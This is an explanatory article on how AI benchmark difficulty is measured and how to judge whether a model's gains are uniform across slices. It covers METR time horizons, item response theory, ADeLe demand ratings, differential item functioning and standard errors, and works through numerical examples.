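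In 2025, models struggled with interactive problems, in which a program has to ask questions to uncover hidden information. LiveCodeBench Pro had only 21 of these, at most seven per difficulty tier if they were spread evenly. *InteractBench* (2026) consists entirely of such problems, split by difficulty. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the share solved on a single attempt rose from 59% to 80% in the easiest tier, from 26% to 51% in the middle one and from 9% to 37% in the hardest. Interactive problems are still a special weakness only if Gemini 3 Pro does worse on them than on other problems of the same difficulty.

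## What difficulty tiers measure, and whether skill carries between them

Comparing two kinds of problem at the same difficulty requires a way to measure difficulty. The time humans take, expert ratings, models' success rates and item response theory can sort the same tasks differently, so "hard" doesn't mean the same thing in every table of results.

### Timing people

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks that take between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour task is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies.

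METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean gives less weight to one slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. METR had no human times for 21 of the original tasks, so its researchers estimated those times.

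The model then attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human performance. Finally, a statistical program fits a curve to the results:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic curve, t is how long the task takes people, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The program fits h and β to the model's results, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble many others. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For example, if h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the curve predicts success on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. This model's 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

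A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the models complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

The main advantage of measuring difficulty in human time is that the measure is meaningful outside the test, but the result depends on which people METR times. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job. On real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes could count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours. Models' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times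 would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

METR also ignores failed attempts, and nearly half of the human attempts at the longer tasks in the original study failed. People who give up would probably have needed more time than those who succeed, so the recorded task lengths are probably too short. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

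Even a correct human time is only a rough guide to whether a model can do a particular task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time. A "two-hour" tier is therefore mostly a mixture of tasks GPT-5 can do and tasks it can't.

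### Asking experts

Expert ratings of difficulty are much cheaper to collect than timings of people doing the tasks. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on 150 multiple-choice questions about Arabic spelling, grammar, word structure, syntax and reading comprehension. Three annotators rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and the majority rating gave 50 easy, 74 medium and 26 hard questions.

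The models' median accuracy was higher on hard questions (54%) than on medium ones (50%), and highest on easy ones (58%). The leading models' accuracy did follow the experts' order, falling from about 76% on easy questions to 69% on hard ones. Qwen3-8B-Base showed a larger reversal, scoring 58.0% on easy questions, 50.0% on medium ones and 73.1% on hard ones. However, it got only six more hard questions right (19 of 26) than it would have at its medium-tier rate. It is also an unusual case picked from 35 models, so the medians are better evidence.

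Zbib and colleagues suggest that the hard questions may use constructions or vocabulary that are common in models' training text. A rule that most people half remember from school could appear in many of the grammar books a model was trained on. Hard questions about word structure could be easier for models than medium ones, but accuracy on syntax questions fell with each tier. The benchmark has 30 questions in each category, but the mix of categories may differ between tiers, which could produce some of the reversal.

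How the team selected questions may also have weakened the ratings. Before the annotators rated the questions, native speakers who were not experts reviewed them, and the team kept only those this group found challenging. The "easy" questions are therefore not very easy, and models will more often score higher on a harder tier than on an easier one when the real differences between tiers are small.

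### Counting the models that succeed

An evaluator who wants tiers that match what models find hard can define them by models' results. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, did this for CMiLBench, a benchmark of 24,663 items in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. They ran 14 models and sorted the items with a definite right answer by how many models got them right:

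| Tier | Models correct, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Very easy | 12–14 |
| Easy | 9–11 |
| Medium | 6–8 |
| Hard | 3–5 |
| Very hard | 0–2 |

Li and colleagues then reported the scores of the same 14 models in each tier. Scores fell steadily from very easy to very hard, which they take as evidence that the tiers capture task complexity. But the cut-offs guarantee a fall on these items, because the models' average score can't exceed 2/14 (14%) in the very hard tier or be below 12/14 (86%) in the very easy tier.

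The same pattern would appear even if no item were harder than any other. If 14 models answered 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 65 questions would by chance get two or fewer correct answers and land in the very hard tier. The models' average scores would fall from 87% in the very easy tier through 68%, 50% and 32% to 13% in the very hard tier, but a fifteenth coin-tossing model would score about 50% in every tier.

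The actual CMiLBench items surely differ in difficulty, and testing a fifteenth model would show by how much. Until then, comparisons between the tiers are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report that commercial models scored 1.2 times as high as open-source ones on easy items but 2.8 times as high on very hard ones. They suggest that larger scale and better alignment mainly help with complex reasoning. But if at most two of the 14 models can solve an item, those two will usually be among the strongest, so the ratio would grow in the hardest tier whatever kind of ability the items tested.

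Selecting tasks that a model has failed can also make its next result look like progress when its ability hasn't changed. Difficulty labels go out of date too. If two models solved an item this year, 12 of the next 14 may solve it, which would move the same item from very hard to very easy.

### Item response theory

A simple count is also misleading when different models have attempted different tasks, because a task solved by half of a group of strong models is harder than one solved by half of a group of weak models. Item response theory corrects for this by taking the models' abilities into account.

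Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the simplest version, the Rasch model, which gives every question the same discrimination. When every model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as a simple count of correct answers, so it does not remove the circularity by itself. Kordi and colleagues reduced the problem by using published results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six benchmarks, so that no single model had much influence on a question's estimated difficulty. They then tested models from the Qwen3 family, which had played no part in the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest questions to the hardest, which would not have happened with the coin-tossing models.

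They also compared these difficulties with human measures such as school grade, expert rating, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The two highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of steps in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Neither measure correlated consistently with difficulty across benchmarks, since the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro.

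The time a task takes people is a much better predictor of its difficulty for AI on METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian fitted an item response model to METR's data and found that this time predicts difficulty well overall. Their estimates of the AI models' abilities, once rescaled, were almost identical to the time horizons from METR's simpler method.

The range of the tasks probably explains much of this contrast. METR's original tasks took people from one second to 30 hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty can separate such extremes. Questions from one exam are much closer in difficulty. METR's human times are also a poor guide to difficulty for AI within a narrower range, between 2 and 30 minutes.

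The relationship between human time and AI success can also fail outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of tasks that people do quickly but AI struggles with, and adds that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

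*BRIDGE* (2026) tries to combine the benefits of both methods by estimating difficulty from models' results and then converting it to human time. An evaluator could then estimate how long a new benchmark's tasks take people without paying anyone to attempt them. But the conversion can only be as good as the relationship between difficulty for models and human time. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are equally difficult for models, an evaluator can't tell them apart from the models' results.

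### Why "hard" differs between intents

CMiLBench assigns difficulty tiers by a different rule for each type of task, because counting correct answers doesn't work for a translation or an essay. It sorts translation and reading-comprehension tasks by how closely the answers match a reference text, and open-ended questions by the score a language model gives the answers. A multiple-choice or open-ended question with an average score of about 30% of the maximum is in the hard tier, but a translation or reading question with the same average is in the medium tier. A model that gains 10 points on both hard multiple-choice questions and hard translations has therefore not necessarily improved on equally difficult work.

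Guessing adds to the mismatch. If 14 models guessed at random on questions with four options, 61% of the questions would fall in the hard tier and only 28% in the very hard tier, even though no model understood any of them. A model can't produce a good translation by guessing, so nearly all the translations that no model could manage would count as very hard.

Builders create a similar problem when they set tiers separately for each intent. In a programming benchmark, they might call the harder half of the bug-fixing tasks "hard" and do the same for code explanation. If fixing bugs is generally more difficult than explaining code, a "hard" explanation task might be no more difficult than an "easy" bug-fixing task.

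Putting every task on one difficulty scale helps, but each scale has a limitation. Tasks of both intents could be measured by how many minutes they take a person, but METR expects models' time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. An hour of debugging and an hour of explaining may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Item response theory would place both on a scale based on models' results, but its standard form assumes that a single ability determines performance on all tasks, which is usually what an evaluator who splits results by intent is trying to test.

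### ADeLe: rating several demands

A single difficulty rating also doesn't show why a task is hard. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on more than 8,000 scanned questions from civil service exams in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. On 50 of the questions, every model was wrong. Those questions came disproportionately from regions with complex non-Latin scripts and dense page layouts, so a "very hard" tier made from them would probably test reading a scan more than knowing law or administration. A developer could raise a model's score on that tier by improving only its vision.

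*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) replaces the single difficulty rating with separate ratings of the demands a task makes. Its system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates every task on nearly 20 scales. Some scales cover mental abilities, such as verbal comprehension, attention, and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking). Others cover knowledge of particular fields. The rest cover features that affect the result but aren't tied to any one ability: how much material the task contains, how unusual it is, and how hard its answer is to guess.

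ADeLe defines the levels of each scale in written rubrics, and a language model, GPT-4o, uses them to rate each task. Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with people's. Because the rubrics set the levels, the models under test don't affect them, and they don't change when stronger models appear. ADeLe therefore avoids the circularity of CMiLBench's tiers.

The evaluator then draws a characteristic curve for each model on each scale, showing how the model's success rate changes as the demand rises. The level at which the curve crosses 50% can serve as a measure of the model's ability on that scale, much as a time horizon measures ability in hours. This measure can mislead if the tasks that require the most reasoning also require the most knowledge, because a lack of knowledge would then look like a lack of reasoning. The evaluator therefore has to choose the tasks for each curve so that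 other demands don't cause the failures.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a slice score measures a capability only when the evaluation takes the tasks' demands into account. Ordinarily it doesn't, so a model that scores 70% on a "reasoning" slice may be good at reasoning or may have had easy questions.

They also use the ratings for prediction. A program they call an assessor takes a task's demand levels and predicts whether a particular model will solve it, even if nobody has tested the model on that task. This is more ambitious than predicting a model's average score on a benchmark, because the assessor has to be right about individual tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate a model's risk of failure before it answers.

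Zhou and colleagues also wrote a rubric for a single generic difficulty rating to use as a baseline for their scales. A profile of demands should predict better than this baseline when models have different strengths. Suppose one task has a knowledge demand of 4 and a reasoning demand of 2, and another has the reverse, so both get a generic rating of 3. A model with an ability of 5 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning will probably solve the first task and fail the second, but the generic rating gives the same forecast for both. For a model that is equally good at knowledge and reasoning, the extra detail would add little.

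Like expert ratings, ADeLe relies partly on people's idea of a demanding task, which may not match what is hard for models. Zhou and colleagues adapted many of its scales from research on human and animal cognition. Unlike a bare expert label, though, each scale can be checked against a model's results. If the model's success rate doesn't fall as the rated demand rises, the scale isn't measuring difficulty for that model.

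### Training on one tier and testing on the others

A gain in one tier would suggest gains in the others if skill carried between tiers. Models that do well in one tier of AraLingBench tend to do well in the others, with correlations above 0.65. But, as with coding and mathematics, a correlation across many models doesn't show what happens when a developer improves one model in one area.

Kordi and colleagues tested this directly. They sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks by difficulty and divided them into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned a model on one group, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy with that of the original model. They repeated this for every group and for seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

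The gains were largest in groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the gap widened. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro did well on other easy questions but much worse on the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest groups made the model worse at easy questions than it had been before training. There were exceptions to this pattern. Training on ARC, a set of school science questions, made almost no difference in any group, and gains on GSM8K spread moderately well in the Qwen models, though not in the Llama ones.

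Some earlier experiments found that training on easy examples was nearly as good as training on hard ones, while others found that hard examples worked best. Kordi and colleagues think human difficulty labels caused some of this disagreement. If those labels barely match what is difficult for models, an "easy" training set contains many questions that are hard for a model, and skill will seem to carry further between tiers than it does. Earlier studies also often compared only two or three broad tiers.

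The experiment has a confounding problem, because questions of similar difficulty may also be similar in other ways. If most of BBH's hardest questions come from a few kinds of puzzle, training on some of them will help with the rest because the puzzles are alike rather than because they are equally hard. Separating the two effects would require training and testing on the same kinds of puzzle at every difficulty level. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning on small training sets, from about 76 questions to about 1,200, so the results are better evidence about small, targeted updates than about a new generation of models.

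### What fine-tuning changed on a mathematics test

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, looked at the same issue using training examples of mixed difficulty. Their test was the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 questions. They used several models' results to sort the questions into four tiers, with 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard questions. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different numbers of worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. These are the average accuracies, in percent, mostly over eight attempts per question:

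| Training examples | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |

The first 1,000 training examples raised the overall score by 41 points, and nearly two-thirds of that gain came from the ten medium questions. Increasing the number to 20,000 added only 8 points overall, almost all from the hard tier. The score on the extremely hard tier stayed near zero throughout. The same kind of training therefore improved different tiers depending on how much of it the model had already received.

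The subject of the examples mattered little. Models trained on 1,000 examples from a single branch of mathematics, such as algebra or geometry, all scored between 87% and 93% on the medium questions. Sun and colleagues conclude that these questions mainly required R1's style of long, self-checking reasoning, which a model could learn from any branch.

Progress on hard questions was slower, partly because they involve more steps. If each step is independent and succeeds 90% of the time, a two-step solution works 81% of the time and a ten-step one only 35%. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, those figures would be 90% and 60%. By this explanation, models need more reliability on the hard tier rather than a new skill. Accuracy on that tier levelled off at about 65%, even for a public model trained on roughly a million examples. Models that used reinforcement learning or external tools scored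 between 71% and 78%.

Some of this pattern follows from how Sun and colleagues defined the tiers. They put a question in the medium tier if models fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples solved it more than half the time, so it is not very surprising that another model with 1,000 examples also solved most of those questions. The result for single subjects is more informative because those models had trained on different material. The steady growth in the hard tier is also more informative. The extremely hard tier has only four questions, which is too few to show much. Each model makes 32 attempts in total, so one lucky success adds 3 points to its score.

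The results also come from one 32-billion-parameter model in early 2025, so the near-zero scores on the hardest questions don't show what current models can do. The uneven gains still matter when reading a tiered report. If Upgrade B's developer had published only the 24-point gain on hard bug fixing, a buyer couldn't safely assume that easy bug fixing had improved too, or even that it hadn't got worse.

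## Why the answer depends on the scale of measurement

In the mathematics experiment by Sun and colleagues, 1,000 training examples raised the model's score from 13.8% to 93.4% on medium questions and from 1.0% to 28.4% on hard ones. The medium tier gained about three times as many percentage points as the hard tier (80 against 27), but the gains in log-odds were close to uniform (4.5 and 3.7). A claim that an upgrade was uniform or narrow is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the scale.

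Upgrade A added 6 percentage points in all four cells of the invented programming benchmark, but other ways of expressing the same results give different answers:

| Measure of the gain | Easy tasks, 80% to 86% | Hard tasks, 40% to 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 6 | 6 |
| Log-odds | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Share of failures removed | 30% | 10% |
| Relative increase in successes | 7.5% | 15% |

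The easy tasks gained three times as much as the hard tasks when measured by the share of failures removed, but only half as much when measured by the relative increase in successes.

The right measure depends on its purpose. A firm that pays the same to redo any failed task should use percentage points, because the upgrade leaves it six fewer tasks per hundred to redo, whether the tasks are easy or hard. A firm that chains ten tasks together, where one failure spoils the whole job, should look at failures. Ten easy tasks in a row all succeed 11% of the time before the upgrade and 22% after it, while ten hard tasks in a row almost never all succeed.

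*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from driving. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. It is harder to tell whether a model's ability rose equally in every slice, because ability, unlike speed and time, can't be observed directly.

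### Floor and ceiling effects

Suppose an upgrade adds 1 to the log-odds of success in each of three difficulty tiers. The easy tier rises from 90% to 96%, the middle tier from 50% to 73%, and the hard tier from 5% to 12.5%. Someone who reads only the percentages will conclude that the upgrade mainly helped with the middle tier.

The easy tier shows a ceiling effect, since a score near 100% has little room to rise. The hard tier shows a floor effect, since a model can improve a lot before it solves many more of the tasks. Scores on Sun and colleagues' extremely hard tier stayed near zero however much they trained the model. The model may not have improved on those questions, or it may have improved too little to solve them.

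Log-odds correct for this compression but magnify the effect of chance on scores near 0% or 100%. The 1.0% score on hard questions before training corresponds to one success in 96 attempts. One more success would have raised that score to 2.1% and reduced the gain in log-odds from 3.7 to 2.9. For a score of exactly zero, log-odds are undefined.

Multiple-choice tests also have a higher floor, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. One of the item response models that Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fit in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* allows for this with a guessing parameter, c:

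P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, and a, θ and b are discrimination, ability and difficulty, as before. If c is 0.25, the logistic part is 6.7% at a score of 30% and 20% at a score of 40%. The gain from 30% to 40% is then 1.25 in log-odds, rather than the 0.44 calculated from the raw scores.

Researchers tend to know about floor and ceiling effects, which Wagenmakers and colleagues regard as one symptom of a deeper problem: the relationship between a score and the underlying quantity is usually unknown and rarely linear. The choice of scale still matters for Upgrade A, even though its scores all lie between 40% and 86%, well away from both ends.

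### Differences that survive any change of scale

Some comparisons give the same result on every scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, identified which ones do in memory experiments. In a hypothetical example, recall falls faster over time in one condition than in another, and a researcher concludes that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four curves that could relate the quality of stored information to the chance of recall. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it, and one reversed it. If we know only that the curve always rises, we can safely interpret a difference in effect only when the order of the conditions changes or two conditions tie.

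Suppose one slice's score goes from a to a′ and another's goes from b to b′. Changing the scale replaces every score s with f(s), where f can be any function that keeps scores in the same order. The gains become f(a′) − f(a) and f(b′) − f(b).

If the first slice's score rises while the second's falls or stays the same, the first slice has improved more on every scale, because its gain is positive and the second's is negative or zero whatever f is.

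If both slices rise and the range from b to b′ lies inside the range from a to a′, the first gain splits into three parts:

f(a′) − f(a) = [f(b) − f(a)] + [f(b′) − f(b)] + [f(a′) − f(b′)]

The middle part is the second slice's gain, and the other two parts are positive, so the first slice has again improved more on every scale. The same reasoning holds if the ranges share one end, so two slices that start at the same score are always comparable.

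If neither range contains the other, each includes scores that the other lacks, so the scale determines which slice gains more. Stretching the lower scores enough makes the lower slice's gain larger, and stretching the higher scores enough makes the higher slice's gain larger. Some scale in between makes the gains equal.

Upgrade A raised scores on hard tasks from 40% to 46% and on easy tasks from 80% to 86%. These gains are equal only in percentage points, so whether the upgrade favoured either difficulty tier depends on the scale. Within each tier, bug fixing and explanation had equal scores both before and after the upgrade, so the gain was uniform across intents on any scale. Upgrade B raised hard bug fixing from 40% to 64% and left the other three combinations of intent and difficulty unchanged, so its gain was narrow on every scale.

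For Upgrade B, the hard part is establishing "unchanged". That requires evidence that one effect is exactly zero, and failing to find a significant change isn't evidence of that. Small changes are especially easy to miss near a floor or ceiling. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable". They classified 66 significant interactions from one psychology journal's 2008 volume, many of them by eye. Only four were clearly safe from a change of scale, and another 42 were borderline.

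Suppose Upgrade B really raised each of the other cells by one point. Hard explanation would go from 40% to 41%, which is inside hard bug fixing's range of 40% to 64%, so hard bug fixing would still have gained more on every scale. The easy cells would go from 80% to 81%, which is outside that range, so their gains could equal the 24-point gain, but only on a scale that counted one point at 80% as much as the 24 points from 40% to 64%. It's hard to think of a reason to use such a scale. In log-odds, the easy cells would gain 0.06 and hard bug fixing 0.98. A comparison can therefore fail the strict test and still be convincing, if the difference holds on every scale that someone might reasonably choose.

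Partial knowledge of the curve also helps. On the upper half of an S-shaped curve, each extra point requires a larger increase in ability than the last. If two slices are both on that half and the higher one gains at least as many points, its ability has increased more. A rise from 80% to 86% is then more progress than a rise from 60% to 66%, even if we don't know the exact curve. Knowing only that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help, as Loftus points out, because on the lower half each extra point requires a smaller increase in ability than the last.

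With three models and three slices, it is sometimes possible to rule out uniform gains even when no pair of slices is enough. These scores, in percent, come from one of Loftus's examples, with models and slices in place of experimental conditions:

| Model | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 10 | 35 | 55 |
| Middle | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Newest | 50 | 70 | 90 |

For any two of these models, the range between their scores on one slice never contains the range between their scores on another. If there were a scale on which every upgrade changed the scores on all slices by the same amount, each score on that scale would be the sum of a number for the model and a number for the slice.

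The newest model's 70 on slice 2 beats the middle model's 65 on slice 3, so newest + slice 2 > middle + slice 3. The middle model's 45 on slice 1 beats the oldest model's 35 on slice 2, so middle + slice 1 > oldest + slice 2. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives newest + slice 1 > oldest + slice 3. But the newest model scored 50 on slice 1 and the oldest scored 55 on slice 3, so no scale can make all these gains uniform. The requirement that the first two inequalities imply the third is called double cancellation, and Loftus takes it from measurement theory.

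### Comparing test-takers of equal ability

Exam designers have a similar problem with single questions. A mathematics question with difficult wording may disadvantage second-language speakers compared with native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers from two groups have different chances of getting it right despite having the same overall ability. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from "impact", the difference between the groups before matching on ability.

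The Educational Testing Service, a large American exam organisation, detects DIF with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. The same calculation works for language models. Suppose an evaluator has results from 40 models by developer X and 40 by developer Y. The evaluator sorts the models into two bands by their overall scores and then looks at one bug-fixing task:

| Ability band | X solved | X failed | Y solved | Y failed |
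|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Upper | 8 | 2 | 20 | 10 |

Overall, Y's models did better on this task, with 22 successes to X's 18. But most of Y's models are in the upper band, and most of X's are in the lower one. Within each band, X's models did better, by 33% to 20% in the lower and 80% to 67% in the upper.

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands. Call the four counts in a row A, B, C and D, from left to right, and their total T. Then

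α = (sum of A × D / T) / (sum of B × C / T)

Here the numerator is 10 × 8/40 + 8 × 10/40 = 4 and the denominator is 20 × 2/40 + 2 × 20/40 = 2, so α = 2. At equal overall ability, X's models have twice the odds of solving the task. An α of 1 would mean no difference. Under the Educational Testing Service's guidelines, a ratio below 1.5 is negligible and one of 2 or more is large. When the other group is ahead, the same limits apply to the inverse ratio.

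Matching avoids part of the scale problem. Within a band, both groups have similar ability and face the same task, so X's 33% is higher than Y's 20% on any scale. The size of the difference still depends on the scale, and α measures it by comparing odds.

The procedure requires a record of which models solved which tasks, which slice averages don't provide, and it requires many models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*, a published table of results on following precise instructions, covers 294 tasks but only one model, so it can't be used to test for DIF. An old model and its successor are also too few, but an evaluator can estimate the tasks' difficulties from many other models and look for tasks on which the new model does much better or worse than expected from its overall ability.

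Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, cites a proof that under the Rasch model, and with suitable matching, an item with the same response curve in both groups will show no Mantel-Haenszel difference. The Rasch model assumes that all items have equal discrimination, which benchmark tasks don't have, so the proof doesn't cover them.

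### DIF in language models

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They had results for 81 models on 398 requests and compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three ability bands. They set the threshold for flagging a difference by simulating 5,000 sets of results in which the developers did not differ.

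When Stewart and colleagues matched models on one overall refusal score, they flagged 13 requests. HarmBench has three types of request: direct ones, ones inside a longer scenario, and ones for copyrighted text. When they instead matched models on the scores within each type, only one request was still flagged.

Different profiles would produce this pattern. Suppose one developer's models are better at withholding copyrighted text and worse at refusing direct requests. Compared with models that have the same total, they will look unusually good on copyright requests and unusually bad on direct ones, but both differences disappear after matching within each type. Stewart and colleagues don't claim to have established this explanation. Matching within a type can also hide a real difference between developers, because it estimates ability from the same requests that are being tested. The sample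 is also small, with eleven models, and models from one developer share training methods.

They also compared closed models, which had a mean score of 0.776, with open models, which had a mean of 0.507. The procedure flagged no requests. A large gap in averages can occur without detectable DIF if the stronger group's lead on every item is about as large as its overall ability predicts.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared students with six chatbots on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. They ran each chatbot 20 times and treated every run as a test-taker, although repeated runs of one model are much more alike than 20 students are. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 46 of the 62 questions as functioning differently for students and chatbots. Logistic regression, which predicts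 success from ability and group, flagged 20.

Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times to see how many flags were false. Mantel-Haenszel still flagged many questions once or twice, and some in 8% to 10% of the runs. The regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam and was unstable on only a few chemistry questions, most of which barely separated strong students from weak ones.

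The directions in their published Mantel-Haenszel table may be wrong. On all 20 questions that both methods flagged, that table and the regression table list opposite groups as having the advantage. The two methods are unlikely to disagree on every question, so one table probably has its labels reversed. The regression's directions fit the raw chemistry results. On a question about conservation of matter, for example, the regression shows an advantage for the chatbots, which were right 98% of the time against 48% for students. According to the regression, chatbots did relatively well on questions with formal rules and relatively badly on ones that involved diagrams, implied meanings or long calculations.

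Dhar and colleagues used an item response version of the test to compare languages. They had about 100 models answer MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems, in 11 languages, and a version of MMLU in seven. Low scores in Swahili could mean that the Swahili questions are harder or that the models are weaker in Swahili. To separate these explanations, they aligned each language's scale with the English one, using as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was steadiest across languages.

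They traced the instability to particular questions that became harder or easier in translation, not to some languages being harder overall. Some of MGSM's 250 problems kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved across almost the whole range. Equal gains on the English and Swahili versions of a translated test may therefore not be gains on equally difficult questions.

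### Are benchmark scores only ordinal?

Some critics argue that benchmarks show only which model is better, not by how much. If so, their scores are ordinal, like finishing positions in a race, and a comparison is meaningful only if it stays true under every change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. The claim that ability rose equally in every slice usually does not meet this condition.

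The same problem affects trends. If a model's time horizon goes from one hour to two and then to four, progress is steady when measured in doublings and accelerating when measured in hours. The horizons alone can't show which description fits the growth in ability.

Defenders of item response theory can reply that its scale makes predictions that may turn out to be false. Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of success are θ − b. If an upgrade raises ability from θ₁ to θ₂, the gain on any task is

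(θ₂ − b) − (θ₁ − b) = θ₂ − θ₁

The task's difficulty cancels out, so the upgrade must add the same amount of log-odds to every task. If many models' results fit this pattern, that is a good reason to measure gains in log-odds and to treat departures as narrow gains. Upgrade A would be a departure, because it adds 0.43 log-odds on easy tasks and 0.25 on hard ones.

Replacing the logistic curve with a similar one usually changes little, except where success rates are close to 0% or 100%. Upgrade A's gain on easy tasks is 1.75 times its gain on hard tasks when measured in log-odds, and about 1.6 times when measured on a scale based on the normal distribution.

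Unequal discrimination is a more serious problem, because the same rise in ability then raises the log-odds of success by different amounts on different tasks. Suppose an upgrade raises a single ability by 0.49. Success on hard bug-fixing tasks with a discrimination of 2 goes from 40% to 64%, while success on hard explanation tasks with a discrimination of 0.5 goes from 40% to 46%. Bug fixing gained more on any scale that treats the two slices alike, but the model didn't become specially skilled at it. A fourfold difference in discrimination is well within the range that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found inside single benchmarks. Unequal discrimination can't explain Upgrade B, which left the explanation scores unchanged.

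An evaluator can estimate discrimination and correct for it, but the estimates may not apply to another version of a test. Dhar and colleagues measured how similarly questions ranked across the 11 language versions of MGSM, on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.53 when questions were ranked by difficulty but only 0.19 when they were ranked by discrimination.

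The assumption of a single ability can fail too. On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues compared how well different models of ability predicted held-out results. The best single-ability model had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with a separate ability for each of the three types of request. For that benchmark, log-odds on one overall scale would be a poor way to judge whether an upgrade was uniform, though a separate scale for each type may still be usable.

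A buyer who only wants to know how many more tasks a model will complete can use percentage points. Evaluators who make claims about ability should publish each slice's old and new scores as well as the gain, so that readers can check whether one slice's range contains another's or convert the scores to log-odds.

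## How much of a slice result is chance or selection

A slice's old and new scores both depend partly on luck. The benchmark's builders could have collected different tasks of the same kind, and the model could have answered the same tasks differently on another run. Luck affects small slices most, because good and bad luck are less likely to cancel out over a few tasks.

### Standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the score on the draw and the score on the whole population. For n tasks marked right or wrong and a success rate p,

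SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 10 points, of the true value.

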